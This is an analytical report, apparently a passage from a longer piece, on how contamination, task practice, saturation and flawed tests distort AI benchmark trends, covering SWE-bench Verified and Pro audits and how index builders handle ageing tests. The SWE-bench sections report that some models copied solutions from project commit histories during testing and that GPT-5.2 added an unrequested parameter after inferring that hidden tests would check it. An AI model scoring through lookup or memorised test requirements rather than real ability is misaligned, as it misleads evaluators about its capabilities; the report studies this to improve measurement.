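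The fine-tuning data could also contain test content. Spiesberger and colleagues found semantic duplicates of every MBPP item in Olmo 3's training data, and a set of 600,000 mathematics problems may well include close equivalents of some GSM8K items. Training every model on those problems would equalize the models' exposure to test content as well as their practice with that type of problem.

*Training on the Test Task* therefore suggests that exposure to the test questions is probably not the main reason newer models do better, though it could still account for a few points. The paper also covers only models trained up to June 2024. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Baidu's ERNIE base model wrote out 80% of GSM8K's questions and answers, so it had clearly seen the test itself as well as any practice at the task.

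A newer version of the adjustment has the same ambiguity. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a method that needs no separate training set. It trains each model on one example from the benchmark, then uses reinforcement learning on the remaining questions, which are also the final test. GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics test, ranked models differently before this adjustment, but their rankings largely agreed afterwards. This supports the idea that unequal practice distorts comparisons, but the method also gives every model the test questions, so it can't separate the effect of practice from the effect of seeing the questions.

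### Is practice a real gain in ability?

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues want evaluators to give every model the same task practice before testing it. They compare this practice to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared, so the organisers let everyone do it. The ordinary score measures what a model can do as released, and the adjusted score measures what it can do after practice.

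If MMLU is meant to measure knowledge, getting better at handling lettered options inflates a model's score, even if no test items have leaked. By contrast, a model that learns to solve word problems by practising them, as children do, and can then solve newly written ones has gained the ability GSM8K is meant to measure.

The researchers tested the same fine-tuned models on five newer benchmarks to see how far the effect of practice carries over. The newer models' lead disappeared on GPQA and MuSR. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell by 40% and was no longer significant. It fell by only 19% on MMLU-Pro and by a third on the hardest MATH problems, and remained significant on both.

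Some of what the models learned from practice may apply only to questions with a similar number of options. Most of the fine-tuning questions had four options, while MMLU-Pro's have ten. When the researchers removed six wrong options from each MMLU-Pro question, leaving four, the remaining lead fell from 2.4 to 1.6 points and was no longer significant.

The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, included GPQA and MuSR partly because its makers considered them uncontaminated. Access to GPQA's questions was restricted, and MuSR was new. Newer models still did better on both until older models received the same training on the tests' format. A test can therefore favour models trained on its format even when its items are kept out of training data.

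Any one kind of practice should distort trends only temporarily. It steepens them while it spreads among developers, then stops steepening them once most models have had enough of it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues date the spread of such practice to late 2023, shortly before the April 2024 break in Ho and colleagues' index. The practice may have contributed to that break, but so may the reasoning models that OpenAI released later that year. The distortion can return when a new type of benchmark becomes popular and developers begin training for it.

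### The best score for a given amount of compute

*Prescriptive Scaling* looks for changes over time in a much larger set of models. Zhang, Jin and colleagues asked how high a score developers can reach with a given amount of pre-training compute and any post-training they choose. For each test, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the 98th percentile of scores at each level of compute, using models from one period, and checked it on models from the next, from mid-2024 to March 2025.

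If nothing has changed, about 2% of the newer models should score above the curve. On four of the six tests (BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR), the actual share was within two percentage points of that. The share was higher than expected on the hardest MATH problems and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval, which tests instruction following. The researchers also tested 2,400 models released from April 2024 to March 2026 that were missing from the leaderboard. The best scores still mostly stayed below the old curves, and most of the exceptions were on MATH.

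If the exposure effect had grown quickly on the four stable tests, newer models should have scored above those tests' curves. MMLU-Pro is the most informative of the four because Xu and colleagues found 5% to 16% of its questions in each of the corpora they searched. Stable results on a test with that much known exposure are good evidence that the exposure effect did not grow much among open models in this period.

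The study is less useful for checking earlier changes because its first period includes all models up to June 2024. The change that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found falls inside that period, so the models that set the first curve may already have had plenty of training on the test task. Newer small models are also trained for longer, which lowers their score for a given amount of compute and could hide some inflation.

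The trend is different when model size is held fixed instead of compute. The best attainable MMLU-Pro score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from an estimated 15% at the start of the data to 52% at the end. Newer models of a given size train on much more text, which takes more compute. The first Llama model of that size used 1 trillion tokens, while the similar-sized Qwen1.5-14B used 4 trillion. Much of the rise on MMLU-Pro could therefore come from additional compute, without leaked test items or a change in task practice.

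### Three explanations for the rise in mathematics

For 13-billion-parameter models, the best attainable score on the hardest MATH problems rose from 3% to 94%. Unlike the rise on MMLU-Pro, this can't come only from more pre-training, because the best score also rose for models with the same pre-training compute. Contamination, new training methods and task practice could each produce such a rise:

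- **Contamination:** MATH has been public since 2021, with full solutions. If more copies reached later models' training data, those models would score higher for the same compute.
- **New training methods:** Reinforcement learning on checkable problems and long reasoning before answering can both raise scores, and both take computing power that the study's measure of pre-training compute leaves out.
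- **Task practice:** Collections of mathematics problems for post-training have grown, and a model can learn MATH's style and methods from them without seeing its test items.

The three causes are hard to separate because all of them can act after pre-training. Zhang, Jin and colleagues found that base models scored far below the best post-trained models on MATH, but close to them on MMLU-Pro. They also found that the advance on MATH came mainly from models with the most compute. Larger models learn more from a few copies of a test item, but they may also gain more from better training methods.

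Further experiments could help to separate them. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it accounts for the whole rise.

| Explanation | Do newer models also do better on newly written problems of the same kind? | Does their lead survive equal fine-tuning on similar problems? |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | No | Possibly |
| New training methods | Yes | Probably |
| Task practice | Yes | No |

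Practice probably explains some of newer models' lead on MATH, since equal fine-tuning removed a third of it in the study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues. But their fine-tuning problems contained much less mathematical notation than MATH's, and more similar problems might have removed more of the lead. The models they studied also came out before reasoning models became common. The AIME 2025 comparison found no clear inflation, but it could not rule out inflation shared with MATH-500.

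### Saturation and benchmark age

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied how benchmarks lose their ability to separate the best models. They compared the gap between the first and fifth model on a leaderboard with an estimate of the uncertainty in that gap:

saturation index = exp(−(gap / uncertainty)²)

The index is near 1 when the top five models are too close to tell apart. The researchers count a value of at least 0.7 as high saturation, and 29 of their 60 benchmarks reached it.

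On MATH-500, the top five scores run from 98.2% to 99.2%. The researchers estimate the uncertainty at 3.4 points, which gives an index of 0.92. They deliberately make this estimate large by replacing the number of questions with its square root, so that very large tests don't dominate the results. With the actual 500 questions, the uncertainty would be 0.7 points and the index only 0.14. Using the actual number of questions for every benchmark keeps their order fairly stable, but only 18% stay in the same saturation category, so the count of 29 depends heavily on how the researchers measure uncertainty.

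Older benchmarks are somewhat more saturated. Saturation is high in 42.9% of those less than two years old and 54.5% of those more than five years old, a difference that chance could explain. In a regression with several other factors, age and the number of test questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers keep optimising for a fixed target, but note that their analysis doesn't identify the cause. Older tests have had more time to leak, and developers have also had more time to practise for them and to build better models.

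LiveBench and LiveCodeBench regularly add new questions to limit contamination, yet their indices are 0.99 and 0.77. LiveBench's top scores are only about 79%, so the index can be high even when scores are well below a test's ceiling. The best models can therefore converge even when evaluators refresh the questions.

### Public and hidden test sets

Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks. If leaked items were the main reason that tests saturate, private benchmarks, whose questions are hidden, should stay useful for longer. In slides on the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) list the idea that private test sets offer protection among the myths the study disproves.

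The evidence for this is very weak, because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of the four were saturated, the 95% confidence interval for the share of private benchmarks that are saturated would run from about 7% to 93%, so a large protective effect could easily go unnoticed.

The index also measures how close the top models' scores are to each other, and exposure to leaked items can raise all the scores without bringing them closer together. Suppose the top five models on a 1,000-question test would score between 80% and 84% without exposure, which gives an index of 0.84. If exposure adds eight points to every score, the range becomes 88% to 92%, and the index falls to 0.75 because the estimated uncertainty shrinks as scores approach 100%. The inflated test therefore looks slightly less saturated. A hidden test could prevent all eight points of inflation and still look no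 less saturated on this index.

The public and private halves of MMLU-CF would allow a more direct comparison. If newer models improved equally on both, the gain could come from task practice or better general ability. Evaluators could then fine-tune older and newer models on the same data to see how much of the gain remained.

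## The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was the standard measure of progress in AI coding for eighteen months. OpenAI released it in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, because models had seen its tasks in training and many of its hardest tasks had faulty tests. The two problems make each other worse, and we can't tell directly from either one how far off the trend line was.

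### Where the tasks came from

On GitHub, users report bugs and request features as "issues", and programmers propose changes to the code as "pull requests". For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories. They kept the accepted ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They also required at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it, which left 2,294 tasks. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. It can't see the tests, and it solves the task only if all of them pass.

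Many of these tasks were unfair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 developers screened 1,699 of them, with three people labelling each task. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three raised a serious objection, which eliminated 68.3% of the tasks, and drew the 500 Verified tasks from the rest. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the Verified tasks, compared with 16% of the original set. OpenAI used the benchmark in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, so the score mattered for safety decisions as well as marketing.

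### Why later models were bound to meet the fixes

A model can learn the fixes in SWE-bench Verified without seeing the benchmark, because a bug fix usually stays in the program's code. For example, a copy of the web framework Django downloaded in 2024 already contains the fixes from 2019. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) looked for the Verified fixes in The Stack v2, a public collection of code with a cutoff of September 2023, and found all 12 repositories and 78.9% of the fixes. SWE-bench came out a month after that cutoff, so a model trained before the benchmark existed could still have learned most of its answers. OpenAI had warned when it launched Verified that large models were "likely to be contaminated" on these tasks.

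Most of the fixes date from before 2023, according to Wu and colleagues, while nearly all the leading models except GPT-4 have cutoffs in 2024 or later. Most models on the trend line could therefore have seen most of the answers. Newer models may have seen more copies or learned more from each one, but exposure did not rise from zero, unlike in the simple example of a test published between two models' cutoffs.

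In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues compared tasks from before and after the start of that year and found little difference in performance for most models. Claude 2 solved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones, even when told which files to edit. Scores that low can't reveal much about whether the models had seen the tasks in training.

### The audit of February 2026

By early 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found that 59.4% of these tasks had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable person or model.

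The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was that the tests accepted only one implementation. In a task from the code checker Pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't named in the task description, so a working solution with a different function name fails. In another 18.8% of tasks, the tests check behaviour that the description leaves out. One such task comes from a pull request to the mathematics library SymPy that fixed three issues. The description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three.

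The 138 tasks were chosen for being hard, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It is 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. If nobody could solve those 82 from their descriptions, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The best score of 80.9% would already have been close to that ceiling, so progress on the benchmark would have slowed however fast coding ability was improving.

### What the models remembered

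OpenAI also had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had the task's description, fix and tests, and up to 15 turns to elicit details. Another model judged how much the answers revealed beyond what was already in GPT-5's questions.

The published examples differ in strength as evidence. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash Preview produced details of the task text and the fix to a username check in Django, including the exact pattern and line numbers. GPT-5.2 wrote out a Django fix from a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted four lines and a comment from the astronomy library Astropy word for word, but the fix in that task deletes those lines. Because they were already in Astropy's code, quoting them is good evidence that the model was familiar with the repository but weaker evidence that it had learned the fix.

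OpenAI published examples of strong recall but not how often it occurred. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives rates for a different set of models. Human experts revealed each issue to a model piece by piece and checked whether it produced details they had not yet shown it. Every model did so on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled parts of the actual fix or tests on more than 18%. An earlier study, *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025), tested whether models could name the file that needed fixing without seeing the repository's structure. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) reports that they succeeded up to 76% of the time, compared with up to 53% for files from outside the benchmark.

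### How flawed tests reward memory

OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI staff had judged almost impossible. One of them, from Django, has tests that require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which isn't in the task description. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that such a parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", inferred that the code it was given might be slightly older, and decided to add the parameter because hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

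OpenAI traces this knowledge to Django's release notes, which are public and contain no solution code. GPT-5.2 still had to write the feature, but it got the missing requirement from memory, and even excellent code would have failed without it. Searching the training data for copies of the fix would not have found this kind of help.

On a fair test, the exposure effect shrinks towards zero as true accuracy approaches 100%, but the flawed tasks in Verified keep true accuracy below that. Suppose two models each solve 380 of the 418 tasks outside the flawed 82, and one also solves 30 of the flawed tasks because it remembers their missing requirements. The models score 76% and 82%. This six-point difference comes entirely from memory, yet it is as large as the progress on the benchmark in its last half-year. Among weaker models, differences on the other 418 tasks would be much larger than this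 one.

The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, but exposure may have raised GPT-5.2's score by more or less than that. The model may have guessed some requirements from the conventions of the surrounding code, and memory may also have helped on tasks outside the 31. Tests can also accept incorrect patches. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems in which 7.8% of the patches that passed Verified's tests were wrong.

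### Did the exposure effect grow?

OpenAI concluded that gains on Verified "increasingly reflect" how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. The audit doesn't establish this trend, because OpenAI didn't estimate how many points exposure added to any model's score, or question older models, such as GPT-4o, in the same way to see whether they recalled less.

The best available evidence on the trend suggests the opposite. Wu and colleagues labelled a task contaminated for a given model if the model seemed to have trained on the repository and the fix was still in the code at the model's cutoff. They then compared each model's best leaderboard result on all 500 tasks with its result on the tasks they judged clean.

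| Model | Released | All tasks | Tasks judged clean | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 22.4% | 12.9% | 42.5% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 47.2% | 33.3% | 29.4% |
| Claude 3.5 | June 2024 | 62.8% | 51.8% | 17.6% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 68.2% | 58.9% | 13.7% |
| Claude 4 | May 2025 | 76.8% | 70.1% | 8.7% |

From GPT-4o to Claude 4, scores rose by 30 points on all tasks and by 37 points on the clean ones. If exposure had inflated newer models' scores more than older models' scores, scores on the clean tasks should have risen less than scores on all tasks.

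There are two reasons to be careful with this comparison. First, the clean tasks are harder. Tasks that would take a developer one to four hours make up 8% of the benchmark but 14% of Claude 4's clean set. Part of each drop therefore comes from difficulty, and a gap caused by difficulty tends to narrow in percentage points as models approach the maximum score. This effect is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the drop also shrinks in log-odds, from 0.58 for GPT-4o to 0.34 for Claude 4. Second, the clean set changes from model to model. It has 129 tasks for GPT-4o and 174 for Claude 4, mainly because projects keep rewriting old code, so a fix that was in the 2023 version may be gone by 2025. Claude 4 could have trained on the 2023 version as well, so some of its "clean" tasks may not be clean, which would make its drop look too small.

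Chen and colleagues tried to measure the benefit of familiarity directly. They disguised each repository by renaming its files, functions and variables and rearranging some of its code, without changing the program's behaviour. The scores of four recent models fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. Most of the drop came from the new names. Rewording the issue alone did not change the scores of GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.4-mini.

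To check that the disguise didn't itself make tasks harder, they tried it on 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 17.27% with or without the disguise. This is a weak check, because the disguise had removed about a quarter of GPT-5.4-mini's successes on Verified, and a proportional drop here would be only about four points, roughly the standard error with 110 tasks. Familiarity with Django also helps a model fix new Django bugs, so the drop on Verified probably overstates what the models gained from having seen these tasks. The experiment covers only recent models, so it can't show whether contamination grows with release date.

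### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had published in September 2025. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks. The 731 public and 858 held-out tasks come from repositories with copyleft licences, which require people who distribute modified versions to share their code on the same terms. The researchers expected AI developers to avoid such code for legal reasons, though nothing technical stops anyone from downloading it. The other 276 tasks come from startups' private code. When OpenAI ran its questioning on Pro, it found fewer and milder cases of recall, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

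OpenAI's recommendation lasted five months. A day after it was made, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported an audit of 100 random tasks, done with Claude's help. The most common fault was tests that barely checked the requested feature. In one task, the original programmers' code treated "is not one of" as "is one of", and the benchmark had copied their tests, so a correct solution would fail.

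In July 2026 OpenAI published its own audit of the public set, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which reports that software agents supervised by researchers judged 200 of the 731 tasks broken and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI settled on an estimate that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

By then the best score was 80.3%, or 587 tasks, which is more than a model could get by solving only the sound tasks. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, the top model must have passed at least 56 of them. Weak tests, which let incomplete fixes through, were the main fault in only about 30 tasks by that count, so the model passed at least 26 tasks whose prompts or tests were unfair in some other way. It may have done so by guessing well or by remembering the solutions. The second audit examined task quality, and OpenAI reported no new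 recall tests with it.

OpenAI reports that scores on SWE-bench Pro rose 57 points in eight months, from 23.3% to 80.3%. The starting figure matches a result that Deng and colleagues report for GPT-5 at medium effort, with a limit of $2 per task. At high effort, GPT-5 scored 25.9% under the same limit and 41.8% in the paper's main results. Starting from 41.8% would reduce the apparent gain by about a third, which is a larger correction than most estimates of exposure would justify.

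### Why the gap between the two benchmarks isn't contamination

When Pro came out, the best models solved over 70% of Verified and, under the spending limit, about 23% of Pro. Memorization doesn't explain the whole gap, because Scale AI deliberately made Pro harder. Deng and colleagues excluded small edits, and the average reference solution changes 107 lines in four files. In Verified, 161 of the 500 fixes change only one or two lines. Pro also covers more programming languages and has its own faulty tests. Nobody has measured separately how much memorization and each of these differences contribute to the gap.

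Pro's private sets don't settle the matter either. GPT-5 at high effort scored 15.7% on the startups' code, well below its public score, but those codebases may just be harder to work in. The held-out set is more like the public one. Deng and colleagues kept it back to test for overfitting and published no scores on it with the paper. Comparing scores on the held-out and public sets would show whether developers had trained on the published tasks, but it could miss exposure through the repositories themselves, which are public in both sets.

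### After the two audits

Both benchmarks are still in use. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that OpenAI reported a Pro score for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with a footnote about evidence of memorisation, and that Anthropic's notes for Claude Opus 4.7 mention suspected memorisation in some tasks from Verified, Pro and a multilingual version. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* charts progress on Pro since GPT-4o. *RealSWE* (2026), published a month after the second audit, selected its 381 tasks from Verified and Pro.

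The evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings when OpenAI's second audit appeared. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories (the records of past changes), which they could do without having memorized them. Cognition also left out both SWE-bench sets when it compared its new coding benchmark with DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench in October 2026.

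OpenAI has not published which tasks it judged flawed in either audit, as Ganhotra points out. The public Verified leaderboard has task-by-task results for well over a hundred submissions, so with OpenAI's labels, anyone could recalculate the old scores without the flawed tasks and see how much of the last two years' rise remains.

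## How trend builders handle ageing benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index still uses SWE-bench Verified, which Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists among 59 tests, along with GSM8K, MMLU and HellaSwag. Keeping an old test leaves its inflated scores in the trend, but dropping it removes scores that connect older models to newer ones. Trend builders can drop an ageing test, flag its scores, give them less weight, replace its questions or keep the questions secret. Unlike Anti-Hack rescoring or equal fine-tuning, which adjust a model's score on a test, these remedies change which scores count. Most of them protect future scores better than they correct the trend so far.

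### Dropping tests

Artificial Analysis often replaces tests in its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of scores. According to the version history in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the index included AIME 2025 from August 2025 to January 2026. Version 4.0, released that January, had ten tests. By version 5.0, in October, Artificial Analysis had dropped six of them and replaced the other four with revised versions.

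When trend builders explain why they drop a test, the reason is usually saturation.

| Change | Date | Tests removed | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard, version 2 | June 2024 | All, including MMLU, HellaSwag and GSM8K | Saturation, contamination and errors |
| Intelligence Index 4.0 | January 2026 | MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench, AIME 2025 | Saturation, according to press reports |
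| Intelligence Index 4.1 | June 2026 | IFBench | Saturation |
| Intelligence Index 4.2 | September 2026 | GPQA Diamond | Saturation |

VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* attributed the changes in version 4.0 to tests becoming obsolete almost as quickly as models improved, and *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* gives the same reason in its title. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench because it no longer separated the best models well enough.

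The Open LLM Leaderboard is the exception in the table. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that models had reached human level on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC, and that some tests contained errors. It also reports signs of contamination, particularly in GSM8K and TruthfulQA, which had ended up in some instruction-training datasets. Hugging Face replaced every test and archived the old results. The leaderboard closed in March 2025, and the Hugging Face user burtenshaw announced the closure without giving a reason. Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page lists the leaderboard as an archived project that evaluated more than 11,000 models.

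A test can leak badly long before it saturates. Baidu's ERNIE base model wrote out 35% of GPQA while scoring only 59% on it, so a rule based on saturation would have kept the test. Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark makers to decide in advance when to revise or retire a test, but they too suggest saturation as the trigger.

Dropping a test works better in an average than in a stitched index, because a model's average depends only on its own scores. If Artificial Analysis removes a leaked test and runs the older models on its replacement, the leaked scores no longer affect the trend. But values from different versions of the index aren't comparable, and some older models are no longer available, while others score close to zero on the new tests. Frequent changes also make an index harder to use, and Artificial Analysis held back updates in 2026 to keep its index stable through several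 major model launches.

### Why Epoch AI keeps old tests

Epoch AI aims for benchmarks that are "diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated, and widely used", but a low risk of contamination isn't one of its criteria. It also added older tests, with scores taken from developers' own reports, because a wider range of difficulty makes the capability estimates more precise. GSM8K and HellaSwag can be used to estimate the capability of a weak model from 2023 much more accurately than recent tests on which it scores near zero.

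New tests join the index regularly. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), seven of the 13 benchmarks that Epoch AI had just begun tracking that July also fed into the index. Adding tests reduces how much any one old test affects the newest models' index scores, but the old results still help to place older models and to set the difficulty of the tests that older and newer models share.

Epoch AI warns readers about contamination, particularly in MATH Level 5, the hardest MATH problems, because many models have trained on mathematical material that may overlap with them. It still includes the test in its index. Epoch AI also thinks developers of open-weight models may optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than other developers, in which case the index would understate how far behind their models are.

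The index does correct for errors in tests. An audit found errors in 43% of the problems in the first three tiers of FrontierMath's first version, so Epoch AI rescales scores on those tiers, treating a raw score of 57% as the maximum. A raw score of 30% becomes about 53%.

This correction can magnify an exposure effect if a model has memorised the answers or requirements of faulty items. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified implied a ceiling of 83.6%. In the earlier example, two equally able models scored 76% and 82% because one had memorised the missing requirements of 30 flawed tasks. Dividing both scores by 0.836 gives 90.9% and 98.1%, which widens the gap in log-odds from 0.36 to 1.63, although the gap is still entirely due to memorisation. Removing the faulty tasks and recalculating the scores would avoid this, but it requires knowing which tasks are faulty.

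### Flagging scores

A leaderboard can keep an old test and mark the scores that exposure to its questions may have raised. The simplest way is to compare the model's release date with the test's. A mathematics leaderboard, for example, can put a warning sign beside every model released after the contest used to test it.

*ResearchBench* (2025), a test of scientific discovery built from papers published in 2024, uses training cutoffs instead. It marks with a dagger each model whose cutoff is before July 2024, then repeats all three of its tasks using only papers published after July, which those models can't have seen in pre-training. The results were very close to those on the full set, which is reassuring, though a small effect of contamination could be hidden if the later papers were easier or harder than the earlier ones.

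*Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) proposes a more detailed flag for tests of AI agents, covering three routes: exposure in training, looking up answers during the test, and leaks through the prompts or software that run the test. An auditor codes each route as open, partial, closed or unknown. An "open" code for looking up answers means that the agent could have done so, not that it did. Because evidence about individual models is rare, the code for training exposure normally applies to the whole benchmark, so it can't show whether newer models gained more.

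Flags based on dates separate older models from newer ones, but they soon lose their value as a test ages. Nearly every leading model is now newer than SWE-bench Verified, so flagging them would give readers little information. Flags also don't change the trend line. Readers can discount a flagged score on a single test, but it is harder to discount an index value that combines many scores, some flagged and some not.

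### Giving old scores less weight

Neither Epoch AI nor Artificial Analysis gives a score less weight as its benchmark ages. Ho and colleagues designed their method to use no information about time. The closest either index comes to this kind of discounting is giving more weight to hidden questions. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the share of private, held-out material in its index to 40% to make the index harder to game. By the same count, the share is at least 45% in version 5.0.1.

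If exposure added ten points to the score on every public test and nothing to scores on the private ones, this change would have cut the inflation in the index from eight points to six. The 40% is a judgement about risk, not an estimate of how much each test has leaked.

An age weight in a stitched index could work like this. The fit would minimise

Σ *w*(*a*) × (actual score − predicted score)², with *w*(*a*) = 2^(−*a*/*h*)

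where *a* is the number of years the test had been public when the model's training data ended, or zero if the data ended first. The half-life *h* is the time it takes for a score's weight to halve. With a half-life of one year, a score with an *a* of four years gets 6% of the weight of a clean one. With a half-life of three years, it gets 40%.

There is no good way to choose between these weightings. Su and colleagues found no gain after benchmarks came out, which suggests using no age weight, while Kocyigit and Yildirim's results suggest that the effect depends on post-training as well as dates. The scores may not help either, because if all the models are newer than all the tests, steady inflation stays in a stitched index whatever the weights.

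### The three remedies in the three-model chain

The three-model chain from the discussion of stitched indices illustrates the limits of these remedies. Only the second model took both tests, and exposure inflated its score on the old one. This raised the third model's estimate by 0.5 units as well.

Retiring the old test before the third model comes out does not change that model's error, because the error comes from the new test's estimated difficulty. Deleting the old test from the whole history removes the error, but it leaves the first model, which took no other test, without any scores, so the trend covers one year instead of two.

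A flag would appear beside the second model's score on the old test, but the third model would have no flag, even though its estimate is just as wrong.

Down-weighting the inflated score doesn't help either when the second model is the only link between the two tests, because the fit then matches every score exactly, whatever the weights. The weights start to matter once the first model also takes the new test and provides a second link. The table gives the third model's error in units of capability, from a fit in log-odds.

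| Weight on the inflated score | One link | Two links |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 0 | No connection to the first model | 0 |

The second link halves the error without any weighting. Halving the weight on the inflated score then reduces the error only from 0.25 to 0.20. Trend builders with a limited budget would therefore probably gain more from testing old models on new benchmarks than from tuning weights.

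### Refreshing the questions

*LiveBench* describes a benchmark that keeps adding questions from recent mathematics competitions, arXiv papers, news articles and datasets. It also includes harder versions of tasks from older tests, such as BIG-Bench Hard. A program marks each response against a known correct answer. The researchers publish the questions, so each batch begins to age as soon as it comes out. Developers can also train on the types of task, even when the questions are new.

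New questions reduce exposure but make scores harder to compare over time. The best models on LiveBench scored below 70% when its paper came out and about 79% in the data Akhtar and colleagues collected. If the questions changed in between, as the design intends, the rise could come from better models, easier questions or both. Comparing LiveCodeBench scores from different months raises the same problem.

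Trend builders could compare the difficulty of a benchmark's versions by keeping some old questions in each new one. If a model scores higher on the new questions than on the old ones, the new ones are probably easier. But the model is also more likely to have seen the old questions. If that raises its score on them, the new questions will look harder than they are, and later models that do well on the new questions will look more capable than they are.

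### Anchor items in exams

Exam boards have long dealt with a similar problem. They write new questions each year but repeat a few old ones, called anchor items, so that they can compare groups who sat different papers. Candidates sometimes pass questions on, and a leaked anchor item makes the new group look stronger than it is.

To look for leaks, analysts estimate each anchor's difficulty separately for the two years. If the new candidates are simply better, all the anchors should look easier by about the same amount. One common check compares each anchor's change in difficulty, *d*, with the typical change:

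*z* = (*d* − median of all *d*) / (0.74 × interquartile range of all *d*)

The interquartile range is the spread of the middle half of the changes, and multiplying it by 0.74 gives roughly a standard deviation. Analysts remove anchors with a large positive or negative *z* and use the remaining anchors to link the two years again.

Suppose five anchors change by −0.2, −0.3, −0.3, −0.4 and −1.2 units, where a minus sign means the question became easier. The last one has a *z* of about −12. The new group appears to be 0.48 units better with all five anchors, but only 0.30 units better without the suspicious one.

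This method works when only a few questions leak. If all five anchors leaked and each became 0.5 units easier, none would stand out, and the analysts would wrongly attribute the whole change to better candidates. This is a bigger danger for AI benchmarks than for exams, because a web crawl can pick up a benchmark's entire file, while an exam candidate may remember two or three questions.

Xiao and Cheng ran a related check on 3,691 benchmark items, using 47 public models and a reworded version of each item. They flagged 215 items as possibly contaminated anchors, nearly all from HellaSwag and ARC. On closer inspection, the flags seemed to arise because rewording had changed some items' difficulty, rather than because particular models had seen them. A check for drifting difficulty can therefore remove sound questions as well as leaked ones.

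The models ranked almost the same on the reworded items, with a correlation of 0.997 between the two rankings and no model moving more than three places. That helps someone choosing between models, but it isn't evidence that the trend is right. If exposure mainly raised the scores of the newest models, the order could stay the same while the trend line became too steep, because many of those models would have been near the top anyway.

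### Running every model on the same new text

AI evaluators have an advantage over exam boards because a saved model doesn't learn anything between tests. Evaluators can therefore run old and new models on the same fresh material, without using anchor items.

Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, did this for 80 base models with 7,000 texts collected in July 2026. The texts include news, fiction, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and code. Instead of asking questions, the researchers measured how well each model predicted the text:

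compression rate = 100 × (−log₂ *p*) / (8 × number of bytes)

Here *p* is the probability the model assigns to the whole text. The more probable the text, the fewer bits a program needs to store it with the model's help. A text of 1,000 bytes normally takes up 8,000 bits. If the model's predictions reduce that to 480 bits, the compression rate is 6%, and a lower rate is better.

The full results let readers compare successive models from one developer on identical text. The table shows three generations of similarly sized Qwen models from Alibaba.

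| Model | All categories | News | English fiction | Computer science papers | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.05% | 8.56% | 10.34% | 7.53% | 4.65% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.80% | 8.61% | 10.21% | 7.22% | 4.33% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.59% | 8.60% | 10.15% | 6.76% | 4.08% |

All three models came out before July 2026, so they can't have trained on these texts unless the texts repeat older material. The overall rate fell by 0.46 points. Going by the study's fitted curve, the larger size of the newer models explains roughly 0.08 of that. The improvement is clearest in scientific papers and code, and there is none in news.

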